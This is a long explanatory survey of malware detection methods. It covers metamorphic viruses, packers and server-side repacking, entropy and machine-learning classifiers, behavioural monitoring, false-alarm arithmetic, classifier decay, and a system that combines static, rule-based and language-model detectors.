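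Disassembling the code, or separating it into instructions, is more precise than a plain search for bytes, which can find a match in the middle of a longer, unrelated instruction. The scanner can then use a state machine, which goes through a list of expected instructions and moves to the next one each time it finds a match. If it reaches the end of the list, the scanner reports the virus. Ször and Ferrie gave the example of Win95/Puron, which executed the same essential instructions in the same order in every copy, with only filler and jumps between them. The state machine ignores the filler, however much there is. For a virus like Zperm, Konstantinou described a preliminary step in which the scanner follows the jumps and puts the scattered pieces back in their original order.

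Some viruses varied too much to be detected with a checklist of instructions, so scanners ran them in an emulator and checked the results. ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, still had to call the operating system to open and change files. In one class of ACG viruses, two registers always held the same two values at one of these calls, however the virus had computed them. A scanner can stop the emulator at each call, compare the registers with a list of known values, and report ACG after enough matches. Evol can be detected in a similar way because the numbers it disguised in its code had to appear in memory in their true form before the operating system could use them.

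Tracing did not catch everything. ACG infected files only on certain days, so a scanner that relied entirely on watching it spread could miss it on other days. Virus Bulletin published an analysis of ACG in July 1999 and regularly used the virus in its tests, but Ször and Ferrie reported in 2001 that most products still missed it from time to time. Tracing was also slow. They warned that detection for a single virus could slow scanning by 5 to 15%, even if the virus existed only in researchers' collections. If these delays simply added up, detection for twenty viruses at 5% each would double the scan time. One remedy was to stop checking a file as soon as the scanner found something in it that the virus never produced. Even so, Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) ranked metamorphism as the hardest form of disguise to deal with.

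Lakhotia and colleagues proposed to undo the rewriting. Evol's rules always made its code longer, so a program that applied them in reverse would always shorten the code and eventually have to stop. If this reduced every copy of Evol to the same short program, one ordinary signature would detect them all. The researchers left open whether it would. Most scanners could already detect Evol by then, so the idea was mainly of interest for viruses that were harder to detect.

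### Statistical detection

Researchers also tried to recognise whole families of metamorphic viruses by their statistics. Konstantinou summarises an experiment from 2006 in which Wing Wong and Mark Stamp used hidden Markov models, which were already common in speech recognition. Such a model treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves among several states that an observer cannot see. Each state has its own probabilities of producing each kind of instruction and of passing to each other state. The probability of a sequence of instructions o₁ to oₙ is

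P(o₁…oₙ) = Σ π(s₁) b(s₁, o₁) · a(s₁, s₂) b(s₂, o₂) · … · a(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) b(sₙ, oₙ)

where π is the probability of starting in a state, a that of moving from one state to the next, and b that of a state producing a particular instruction. The sum runs over every possible sequence of states. Where Symantec's Hancock system modelled harmless software, Wong and Stamp modelled a given family of viruses.

Researchers produced 200 viruses with the Next Generation Virus Creation Kit, a tool that generates highly varied code, and trained models on some of them. The models scored the remaining viruses from the kit higher than normal programs, and a threshold could always separate the two groups. The only false alarms were viruses from other families, which a user would probably want to detect anyway. However, all 200 viruses came from one kit, which wasn't designed to resist this kind of test.

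Mohamed Chouchane and Arun Lakhotia looked for traces of the engine itself. An engine that replaces instructions can keep working only if each copy contains plenty of instructions it can replace. They had observed that more than half of such viruses' original code was replaceable, so they scored programs by how much of their code a known engine could transform. In simulations with Evol's rules, the score distinguished the engine's output well when over half of the original code was replaceable. When just 5% was replaceable, the score worked only for later generations. As with Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine, one description of the engine could in principle cover every virus that used it.

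Both methods work because rewritten code looks odd. A normal program has little reason to compute a simple number in six steps or to jump after every instruction. Ferrie made the same point about JS/Transcript, and added that a scanner can spend extra time on such files because ordinary users seldom have any. To escape detection, a metamorphic virus would have to resemble normal software as well as differ from its other variants, which Wong and Stamp thought would be very challenging for its author. Zmist, which Ferrie and Ször called "the perfect anti-heuristics virus", came closest by hiding among its host's instructions.

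### Why metamorphic viruses stayed rare

Metamorphic viruses did not become one of the great challenges of the decade. Ször and Ferrie had expected them to, especially once somebody combined the technique with a network worm. Simile caused an apparently minor outbreak among large companies in Spain. The Hybris worm, which could download new components, had one for metamorphic infection, but it was a test version that researchers had not found in circulation by 2001. In August 2007, Ször told Konstantinou that he could not recall the name of any metamorphic virus he had examined since 2002.

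One explanation for why metamorphic viruses were so much rarer than polymorphic ones is that they were not worth the effort. Ferrie wrote in 2013 that they had taken their authors months, while researchers had needed only days to detect them, and he wondered why anyone bothered. His estimate counts only the time after a researcher started work, and the long record of missed ACG samples suggests that many companies were much slower than the best ones. The imbalance alone also cannot explain the difference, because writers of polymorphic viruses faced much the same one, yet Konstantinou reports that hundreds of polymorphic engines existed by 2008.

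The difficulty of writing a metamorphic engine explains more of the difference, since few people could do it at all. Zombie made Zperm's engine available to others, and two writers used it for Win95/Bistro, which also rewrote part of its host. But only a handful of viruses came from such borrowing. Polip and Detnat, which caused a worldwide outbreak in 2006, used the easier technique of polymorphism.

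The change in who wrote malware probably mattered most. The best-known metamorphic viruses came from hobbyists who published their work in magazines and wanted to impress each other. By the middle of the decade, much malware came from criminals who wanted money, and for them a metamorphic engine took a lot of work to achieve something they could do more easily in other ways. Ször told Konstantinou that attackers simply wrapped Trojans in packers, tools that compress or encrypt a finished program. A Trojan is a malicious program that poses as something useful and does not copy itself. Trojans made up 45% of the volume of the 50 most common malicious programs reported to Symantec in the second half of 2006. In a conference talk, Lakhotia (2006) described attackers releasing variants in rapid succession, each in a different packer, to overwhelm analysts.

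Walenstein and colleagues thought money might have the opposite effect. In 2007 they predicted that criminals and governments would pay for better engineering, and that highly stable metamorphic malware would soon appear. JS/Transcript appeared six years later and did not fit that description. It searched only the current folder for files to infect, and it stopped with an error if one of them was read-only.

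Every metamorphic program that Walenstein and colleagues knew of carried everything it needed to rewrite itself. This made sense for a virus whose author lost contact with it on release. Criminals who stayed in contact with their malware, or who sent out each copy themselves, could do the rewriting on their own computers and leave the rewriting engine out of the malware.

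## Packers and variants made on the attacker's server

Many criminals used packers instead of metamorphic engines. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine to it. When someone runs the file, this routine restores the program in memory and jumps to its start, and the program behaves as it did before packing. The result resembles the Cascade virus, with the unpacking routine in place of the decryptor, except that the packer itself stays on the attacker's computer. A packer works on almost any program, so attackers can use one without understanding the code they are disguising.

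### Packing in ordinary software

Honest developers pack their programs too. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) gives faster downloads as one reason and protecting intellectual property as another, since nobody can read a packed program's instructions without unpacking it first. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) add preventing licence abuse. They examined files that a security company had analysed for its customers over about three years, and found that at least 75% of the malicious files were packed. The highest packing rate among the harmless files was at least 50%.

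They also cite a study by Rahbarinia and colleagues of three million files that people downloaded from the web in 2014. Known packers appeared in 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones. If a scanner met equal numbers of both, the probability that a packed file was malicious would be

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.54) ≈ 0.52

which is hardly better than a coin toss. Most computers hold far more harmless files than malicious ones, so a scanner that blocked every packed file would mostly block legitimate software.

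### Moving the engine to a server

Once most malware reached its victims by download, attackers could use server-side polymorphism, in which a server runs the packer, or any other mutation engine, and issues a new variant every day or for every download.

Anyone who captured a virus built with Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine also had the engine, and could study its code and generate thousands of test files. Server-side polymorphism keeps the engine on the attacker's server, so researchers can only collect the files the server sends out and guess what else it might produce. They can no longer establish that a scanner detects every possible variant, the standard Bontchev set for the Mutation Engine.

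The operator can check each new file against current antivirus products, discard any that those products detect, and replace the engine overnight without changing the copies already installed. The engine can also be much simpler than a metamorphic one, because it starts from the same unmodified original every time and does not have to analyse its own earlier output.

The main disadvantage for the attacker is that the variation stops if the server goes offline or defenders block its address. The copies in circulation then keep the bytes they have. A program that kept copying itself from machine to machine after that would make identical copies, which a single signature could detect.

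Many attackers no longer needed their malware to copy itself, because they could buy infected computers. In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) studied services that installed other people's malware for a fee. A client supplied a program and paid $100 to $180 for a thousand installations in the most expensive countries, such as the US and the UK, or as little as $7 in the cheapest. The service often hired affiliates to infect the machines with a small program called a downloader, which then fetched the clients' malware from the service.

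Clients usually packed their own malware, while the service packed the downloader for its affiliates and tested whether antivirus products detected it. Both bought their packers from third parties. The services told clients and affiliates not to test files on free online scanners, because those often passed samples on to antivirus companies.

### How often operators repacked

Caballero and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the downloaders' requests but did not run the malware. They sent the requests through 15 countries for three of the services and through two countries for the fourth. They made 1,060,895 downloads and received 9,153 distinct files. The share of distinct files is below 1% partly because they requested files often and from several places at once, so it does not measure how many victims received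 the same file.

In August 2010, the operators repacked each malware family every 11 days on average. The average was 6.5 days for the ten families the researchers downloaded most, excluding kits that several independent criminals might have been using. Two slowly repacked families raised that average considerably, and the median was about 2.9 days. The operators of Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program, repacked it more than twice a day and used 100 different files that month. Another family kept the same file for all 28 days that the researchers observed it.

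Only some Securitysuite files checked whether they were running in a virtual machine, which might indicate a researcher's computer. Caballero and colleagues suggested that the group was using two commercial packers, only one of which offered this check. Swapping packers required no change to the malware itself.

The Zlob service went further and apparently repacked its downloader for every request. The researchers requested it 27 times in a row on behalf of a single affiliate and received 27 working programs, all the same size but each with a different hash.

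Dependence on servers also caused the operators trouble. They frequently changed their download addresses to avoid blacklists, and the researchers' simpler imitation downloaders, which had the old addresses built in, stopped working each time. Real downloaders of the same design presumably lost contact too. One service, GoldInstall, gave out 41 addresses in a month, which worked for 36 days on average, though one lasted only 14 hours. More advanced downloaders fetched a current list of addresses from a control server, so they depended on that server instead.

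### Samples and families

Security companies usually count samples, meaning distinct files. Analysts group samples into a family when they attribute them to the same underlying program. In August 2010, Caballero and colleagues made 313,791 downloads, which yielded roughly 1,900 distinct files (about 0.6%). They sorted the malware into 57 families by the network traffic it produced. These families covered 92% of the downloads but only 36% of the distinct files, or about 12 files per family. The researchers noted that a single unclassified program could account for many of the remaining files if its operator repacked it often.

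Recent counts of new samples differ by more than a factor of two. Kaspersky detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day from November 2024 to October 2025, 7% more than the year before, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*. The German testing institute AV-TEST reported that its collection of Windows malware grew from 920 million samples to 995 million between 2024 and 2025, or about 205,000 a day if those totals are a year apart. AV-TEST's statistics page, *Malware*, gives over 450,000 a day, which includes programs that are merely unwanted. AV-TEST was already giving that number in April 2022, so the figure may be out of date.

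Even the direction of change is unclear. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, registered 309,000 new malware variants a day from mid-2023 to mid-2024, according to Silicon.eu's *BSI Report*. mgm technology partners' *BSI IT Status Report 2025* gives a figure of 280,000 for the following year. That is a fall of about 9%, in a period that overlaps with Kaspersky's 7% rise. In November 2026, the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* reported that the number of new variants sent by e-mail had fallen by 20%. Attacks that exploited software flaws rose by 48% over the same period, so the fall in variants did not mean that attackers were less active.

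None of these figures is a count of programs, and operators can raise the number of samples without writing any new malware. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a later study using data from Google's Safe Browsing service, estimated that commercial installation networks caused over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Malware therefore accounted for somewhat more than 20 million attempts a week, or about three million a day. If attackers had packed each of those downloads separately, they could have produced six times Kaspersky's current daily count from the programs they already had.

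### Automatic unpacking

Generic decryption, the method that worked on polymorphic viruses, also works on many packed programs because they too have to restore themselves in memory. An automatic unpacker can look for a program that writes data into memory and then executes that data, which is how Aghakhani and colleagues define packing.

How well this works depends on the packer. Aghakhani and colleagues describe six types, using a classification by Ugarte and colleagues. In the simplest, which includes the popular packer UPX, one routine restores the whole program and then starts it, so a single snapshot of memory is enough to capture it. Other types use several layers, each of which unpacks the next. The most complex type unpacks only one fragment at a time, which may be a single instruction, so the whole program is never in memory at once and an unpacker has to collect the fragments as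 they appear.

Some malware authors translate their program into an instruction set of their own and include an interpreter to run it, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) describes. An analyst who unpacks such a file finds the interpreter and the program encoded in an unfamiliar instruction set.

Running every file also takes too long, as Nachenberg found with emulators in the 1990s. According to *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021), it is impractical for most detection engines, so antivirus companies mainly run programs in their own laboratories to study new samples and write signatures. A scanner on a user's computer therefore needs a quick way to identify the files that need closer examination.

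### Entropy

One quick test measures the entropy of a file, which is roughly how unpredictable its bytes are. If pᵢ is the share of bytes that have the value i, the entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over the byte values that occur. Take three files of eight bytes each, written here as letters:

| File | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAAAAA | 1 | 0 |
| AAAABBCD | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 |
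| ABCDEFGH | 1/8 each | 3 |

For the second file, the sum is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75. The maximum for a longer file is 8, when all 256 byte values are equally common. Ordinary machine code uses some bytes much more than others, so its entropy is well below 8. Compression removes these regularities and encryption hides them, so both push the entropy close to 8.

A scanner can calculate a file's entropy in a single pass without knowing anything about the packer, but high entropy is evidence only of compression or encryption, which are also normal in images, archives and legitimately packed programs. Packing also does not always raise entropy by much. Aghakhani and colleagues report that the Zeus malware family kept its entropy low, partly by inserting selected bytes into its files. Scanners can also look for the marks of known packers, but one tool that does this, PEiD, missed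 about 30% of packed files in one evaluation.

### Malice or packing

By the late 2010s, several antivirus companies were selling products that used machine learning to classify files by their static features, which a scanner can read without running the file. These classifiers scored well even on packed malware, which was surprising because packing hides most of the program. Many experts suspected that the classifiers had only learned to recognise packing. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with 392,168 programs. About 50,000 came from real-world collections, and the researchers made the rest by packing those programs with widely used packers.

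In the first test, a classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs flagged many packed harmless programs as malicious, as the sceptics would have predicted. In another test, the harmless training programs were packed with one set of packers and the malicious ones with a different set. The classifier learned to judge every file by its packer, regardless of whether the contents were malicious. A separate classifier trained only to identify packers achieved over 99.99% precision and recall for each one.

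When the researchers added packed harmless programs to the training data, spread evenly over the packers, the classifier could then separate packed malware from packed harmless software with relatively few errors. Packers evidently leave some traces of the original program visible, such as the headers of archive files stored inside it. But these traces were not necessarily connected with malicious behavior, and the classifier did badly on packers it had not seen in training. When the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless programs packed with tElock, 47% of those packed with PECompact and 83% of those packed with kkrunchy. A classifier trained on all the packers in the laboratory set missed 42% of the packed malware from the real-world collection. Poor performance on unfamiliar packers is a serious weakness because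 malware authors often prefer custom ones.

The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypted the entire program and left no trace of the original. The classifier could not tell harmless files from malicious ones at all, even though its training data included files from the same packer.

Commercial products made a simpler mistake and flagged harmless programs that had been packed. The researchers took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Six of the engines relied on machine learning and static features alone, according to their own descriptions, and at least five of those six flagged 553 of the files. One of the researchers worked for Lastline, which sold detection based on running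 programs and so competed with such products, but the team published its data and code.

These false positives can also spread into research. Many studies label their training files using verdicts from the engines on VirusTotal. If the engines flag harmless packed programs as malicious, a classifier trained on those labels will learn the same mistake, and a test that uses the same labels will count it as correct.

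Later work largely agrees. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) used malware from a commercial feed and found that static classifiers seemed able to detect samples in off-the-shelf packers, but warned that newer packers could be designed to defeat these classifiers. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) used an explanation tool called TRUSTEE to find which features a classifier relied on. In one experiment every program was packed, half harmless and half malicious, so packing alone could not separate the two groups. The classifier relied mainly on text strings and on fragments of digital certificates, which the harmless programs had and the malicious ones lacked. In a related experiment with some unpacked harmless programs, features of the code itself contributed little. So a poorly trained classifier detects packing and a better trained one detects other features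 that happen to differ between the two groups, but neither has much information about what the packed program does.

### Reputation by signer and by rarity

A certificate can still be useful evidence if a scanner checks it properly. A software publisher signs a program with a secret key, and the certificate links that key to the publisher's name. If anyone alters the signed contents afterwards, the signature check fails. If the check passes, a security company can judge a file it has never seen partly by the publisher's record. A classifier that merely notices certificate-like bytes does not perform this check. A valid certificate does not guarantee that a file is safe, since an attacker who steals a publisher's key can sign malware with it.

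Reputation systems also consider how common a file is. The security product on each computer sends the hashes of unfamiliar files to the company, which records how many customers have each file and when it first appeared. A program that has been on a million computers for a year is probably harmless, because somebody would most likely have noticed if it weren't. Server-side polymorphism can defeat a list of known hashes by giving every victim a different file, but this also makes every file new and rare, and therefore suspicious. An operator who repacks less often makes each file more common, but gives antivirus companies more time to obtain a sample and issue a signature.

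However, much legitimate software is rare too. A company's internal tool may exist on only twenty computers, and every new program is rare at first. A security product that blocked all rare files would block these programs too, so rarity is better used to decide which files to warn about or examine more closely.

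## Heuristic and behavioural detection

A packer can change every byte of a malicious file, but a virus inside it still has to write itself into other programs, and a password stealer still has to send the passwords to somebody. By the early 1990s, some antivirus programs were looking for such actions instead of particular bytes. Heuristic detection flags programs for suspicious general features, without needing a match to a known sample, and behavioural detection flags them for what they do when they run. Either can catch malware that no analyst has seen before. But legitimate programs also write files and send data, so false alarms are a bigger problem than with signatures.

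### Suspicious code

In 1992, Bontchev described heuristic analysers as scanners that look for sequences of instructions with virus-like functions. A DOS program might contain code that searches for program files, opens each one for writing and changes its first instruction. Many legitimate programs do one of these things, but few do all three. A scanner can give points for each and report any file whose total is above a threshold. It relies on the invariant that code for the suspicious function has to be somewhere in the file. But the scanner still has to recognise that code, and a packer hides it until the program or an emulator unpacks it.

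In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005), Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues presented a more exact way to recognise code by its effect. They described each malicious behaviour as a template, a short program with variables in place of particular registers and numbers. A template for a decryptor might read a value from one area of memory, change it, store the result in another area, move on to the next value, and then jump into the second area. The detector searched a program for instructions that could carry out each step. Lakhotia and colleagues had proposed undoing a virus's rewriting, but a template can match code that is still disguised.

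The detector could match a template even when the malware used different registers or put filler between the steps, as long as the filler preserved the values the template needed. If a register must keep its value from one step to the next, code that adds 1 and then subtracts 1 doesn't affect the match, but code that only adds 1 breaks it. The detector compared filler with a list of sequences known to have no effect and passed harder cases to a theorem prover. The templates matched several versions each of the e-mail worms Netsky and Bagle.

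The method provably detects every variant that uses only certain common disguises. It identifies malware by the order in which the program updates memory, so a malware author could still evade it by reaching the same result through a different series of steps. The prototype was also far too slow to check every file on a computer.

### Blocking actions as they happen

A behaviour blocker, which Bontchev called a monitor, stays in memory and intercepts a few dangerous requests to the operating system, such as a request to modify a program file. It either blocks the request or asks the user whether to allow it. A virus has to make such a request whatever its own bytes are, so a blocker needs no update for each new virus.

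Under DOS, however, a virus did not have to make the request in the usual way, because any running program could read and change all of the computer's memory, including the operating system. "Tunneling" viruses found the original operating system routines and called them directly, bypassing the blocker. Blockers also raised many false alarms, because compilers and installers modify program files too. Bontchev expected users who were used to false alarms to overlook a real one. He considered blockers weaker than scanners and almost unusable.

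Later operating systems largely solved the first problem. On Unix and modern Windows, an ordinary program can reach the disk or the network only by making a system call, a request to the protected core of the operating system. Jain's *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* describes the observation behind most methods of preventing intrusions, which is that an attack can do damage only through system calls. Every harmful action will therefore pass through a monitor that checks all system calls, unless the attacker first takes over the core. The monitor still has to distinguish harmful calls from the same calls made by legitimate programs.

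### Learning what is normal

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, avoided having to define malicious behaviour. They recorded the system calls that a trusted program normally makes and looked for departures from the pattern. For each call, they noted which calls followed it one place later, two places later and so on. They illustrated this with a short trace:

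open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a lookahead of three places, the database records that "read" can come directly after "open", that "mmap" can come two places after it, and so on through the trace. Suppose that a new trace has "open" in the fourth position, where the old one had "mmap". Four pairs in the new trace are then missing from the database. For a trace of L calls and a lookahead of k, the number of pairs is

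k × (L − (k + 1)/2) = 3 × (8 − 2) = 18

so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

The researchers built such a database for sendmail, a Unix program that delivers mail. They sent 112 artificial messages that varied in ways such as length, content and forwarding. These messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries for windows of six calls, and almost all of the entries came from roughly the first 3,000 calls. Sendmail was far more regular than the researchers had expected. When they compared other common programs with sendmail's database, between 5% and 32% of the sequences were abnormal.

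They then ran three successful attacks on sendmail and one on lpr, a printing program for which they had built a separate database. Abnormal sequences made up 0.3% to 4.2% of each trace, so all of the attacks were visible. Ordinary faults were visible too. Two mail accounts that forwarded messages to each other in an endless loop produced 1.8% abnormal sequences, a higher share than in two of the four attacks. The researchers had also kept adding normal messages to the database until none produced a mismatch, so the experiment could not measure how many false alarms real mail would cause.

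This method relies on an invariant in the protected program, not in the malware. Sendmail's normal behaviour stays the same until somebody updates or reconfigures it, even if an attacker writes new code for every victim. The method misses attacks that don't change that behaviour. For example, Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who uses a stolen password, or one who grabs a file in the moment before sendmail restricts access to it. They also ignored the details of each call, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening a secret one.

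### Sandboxes and real computers

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a simulated one, on which a security company runs a suspect program and records what it does. The record may list the files the program created, the settings it changed, the other programs it started and the servers it contacted. These actions are the invariant, assuming the program behaves in the sandbox as it would on a victim's machine. A run can take five minutes or more, which is too long for a user who has just clicked on an attachment.

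Security products therefore also monitor programs on the user's own computer (the endpoint). This assumes only that malware will act on the machine it was meant for. Unlike a behaviour blocker, which judges one request at a time, an endpoint monitor can judge a series of actions, none of which is suspicious alone. By the time it has seen enough to judge, the malware is already running, and the product may have to stop it and repair the damage.

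In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared malware detection in sandboxes and on real computers. They tested three machine learning methods that detected about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings at a false positive rate of 1%. They then used the methods on roughly a million recordings of 26,000 programs, which an antivirus company had collected on its customers' computers. Detectors trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17% of the malware there, compared with about 49% for detectors trained on recordings from customers' computers.

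One reason for the gap was that these programs were unusually difficult to detect. The company's earlier checks had already sorted out the easy ones, so the 49% describes only the last stage of the product. Adjusting the sandbox test for this selection reduced its detection rate from 95% to about 60%. The rest of the gap came largely from differences in behaviour. The same program often acted differently on two customers' machines, while related programs in a sandbox produced nearly identical recordings. Some malware also did nothing in the sandbox, so the detectors learned to treat a very short recording as a sign of malware, which it was not on real computers. The researchers' improvements raised the two detection rates only to 22% and 52%.

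### Rare malware and false alarms

Even a much better detector runs into a problem of arithmetic, because most files are harmless. Suppose that a detector checks 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

If a detector scanned a million benign programs and 100 malicious ones, caught 99 of the malicious ones, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the benign ones, about 9% of its alarms would be real. Perfect detection would add just one true alarm, while reducing the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false ones and make about half of the alarms real. At the 1% false positive rate that Kaya and colleagues allowed, the detector would raise 10,000 false alarms.

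*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the same reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. It assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector recognised all twenty records and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person in charge to learn to ignore the alarms. The numbers of intrusions were guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity.

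This is largely why antivirus companies kept using signatures, which have low false positive rates. Signatures can also stop malware before it runs, and Bontchev pointed out that a user who gets a behavioural warning still needs a scanner to identify the virus and find other infected files.

Signatures and behavioural methods also work better in sequence. Suppose signatures recognise 90 of the 100 malicious files in the example, and a list of known legitimate programs clears 99% of the harmless ones. This leaves 10 malicious files and about 10,000 harmless ones for the behavioural detector, which at the same error rates raises about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones. Most of the improvement comes from the list. Without it, the 10 true alarms would be mixed with 1,000 false ones. Real results would be worse, since the remaining files are harder to classify.

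### How learned detectors decay

A learned classifier, like those in the packing experiments, computes its criteria from labelled examples of malicious and harmless files. Static classifiers for Windows typically use features such as the file's size, the system functions it imports, its text strings and how often each byte value occurs. The statistical invariant they depend on is that future malware differs from harmless software in much the same ways as the malware in the training data. No single feature has to stay the same, so a classifier can tolerate many small changes. But malware authors don't have to preserve any of these features. As malware and ordinary software change, the classifier's criteria become less accurate, a problem known as concept drift.

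Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, followed this decay month by month. They used 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless Windows programs, trained a static classifier on the files that had appeared by September 2019, and tested it on each of the next twelve months. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real:

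F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's score, out of a perfect 1, began at 0.975, stayed high for about eight months, and then fell quickly to 0.91 by the end of the year. New malware families caused part of the decline, but the familiar families had also changed. The classifier missed under 5% of malware from familiar families in each of the first nine months, and about 15% in the last month.

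The researchers compared it with rules about behaviour. Gemini, Google's large language model, read the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious programs from the training period and wrote 13,998 rules for recognising what they did. The researchers kept the 8,648 rules that worked properly and flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs. If only a few rules matched a program, Gemini classified it from its report. This system missed between 3% and 7% of malware from familiar families throughout the year, with no clear trend.

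The behavioural classifier also did better than the static one on most new families. Fynloski, for instance, first appeared four months after the training period. The static classifier labelled one Fynloski sample harmless, but several behavioural rules matched it because it behaved like three older families. An author who updates a program can easily change its size or byte frequencies by accident, but devising a new way to hide files takes deliberate work.

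Older kinds of classifiers trained on the same sandbox reports also declined in the second half of the year, so using behaviour did not in itself prevent decay. Saul and colleagues suspected that Gemini's general knowledge helped it ignore accidental patterns. Gemini might also have seen these well-known samples in its own training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of the test samples, close to the 94.2% that the original rules had caught without Gemini's second opinion. The researchers could not obtain new harmless files, so they could not measure current false positive rates.

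Other studies found different rates of decay. Classifiers did well in *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark whose test files first appeared between one and twelve weeks after the training data. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files from 2019 to 2022. The best detector's score fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52, so a high score at release does not indicate how long a detector will remain effective.

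The decline was even steeper on Android. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best detector initially missed about 2% of malicious apps, but it missed an average of 51% in 2016 and 2017 and 64% from 2018 to 2025, although the results varied widely from year to year. Its false positive rate stayed low throughout. A company could easily overlook this kind of failure because false alarms don't increase.

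The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on recent files. Saul and colleagues added a random 1% of each month's files, with correct labels, to the training data and retrained every month, which raised average recall from 93.6% to 95.8%. But experts have to supply those labels, and without them a company cannot directly measure whether its detector is getting worse. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore focuses on methods that compare the statistics of incoming files with those of earlier ones. A large change can prompt retraining before anyone has confirmed that detection has worsened.

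### Inactive malware, borrowed tools and shared behaviour

Behavioural methods can miss malware that does little in a sandbox. Much malware checks for signs of a sandbox and stays inactive if it finds them, and some waits until the analysis is over. Kaya and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes in some way. Most of the malware that Saul's rules missed had left almost nothing in its sandbox report, in some cases because it had crashed.

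Defenders have tried to make sandboxes harder to recognise, sometimes by using real hardware, but malware authors have continued to find ways to tell them from ordinary computers. A static classifier avoids the problem because it never runs the program. Endpoint monitoring gives defenders another chance to detect malware, because it has to act on the victim's computer to do harm.

An attacker can also carry out much of an attack with tools already on the computer. Windows includes programs for running scripts, copying files and managing other machines, and both administrators and intruders use them. Because these are genuine Microsoft programs, a signature or reputation check finds nothing wrong with them. The security industry calls them LOLBins, short for "living-off-the-land binaries". AVLab's *Assessment of effectiveness of protection against in-the-wild threats in the Windows environment*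 (2025) takes account of newly identified LOLBins in its product tests.

Endpoint products respond by examining the context. A script tool is unremarkable when an administrator starts it, but suspicious when a text document starts it and it then contacts an unknown server. To detect this, the product has to record which program started which, and with what instructions. Forrest and colleagues left out such details. Context reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them, because some administrators do unusual things.

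Malware and harmless software share some behaviour. Gemini called one harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which control how web traffic leaves the machine. The researchers turned this suspicion into a rule but discarded it because it flagged 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs, or 2.3%. Without rules, Gemini wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless programs in a sample of 500.

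The researchers tested each rule on harmless software and removed the worst ones, but the remaining rules together still flagged 1.6% of harmless programs in later months. They then grouped rules that described the same behaviour. Programs that matched more than six groups were automatically classed as malicious, and Gemini decided on those that matched one to six. This reduced the false positive rate to 0.24%, while recall fell only from 94.2% to 93.6%.

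### Combining the methods

The static classifier and the behavioural rules tended to miss different programs. The classifier usually missed malware because it was new, and the rules usually missed it because it had done too little in the sandbox. Saul and colleagues combined the two with Gemini in a system called Trident, which takes a majority vote of the three. The table applies the average rates from their experiment to the earlier example of a million files, 100 of them malicious.

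| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 94 | 16,000 |
| Rules with Gemini's second opinion | 93.6% | 0.24% | 94 | 2,400 |
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% | 94 | 1,000 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 96 | 800 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 96 | 300 |

Trident caught slightly more malware than any of the others and raised far fewer false alarms. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, without retraining. Even so, about three quarters of its alarms in this example would be false. It also needs a sandbox report for every file, so the researchers expected a real product to handle the easy files by other means first.

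Commercial products work in stages. Kaya and colleagues reconstructed a typical sequence from the public documentation of several companies, including Kaspersky and Palo Alto Networks. The product first checks a new file against lists of known files and signatures, which is fast and rarely wrong. If this does not determine whether the file is malicious, a static classifier examines it. If the result is still unclear, the product may let the file run while an endpoint monitor watches what it does. Companies also use the results to update the earlier stages, so once they have identified a new family by its behaviour, a signature or an updated classifier can stop later copies before they run.

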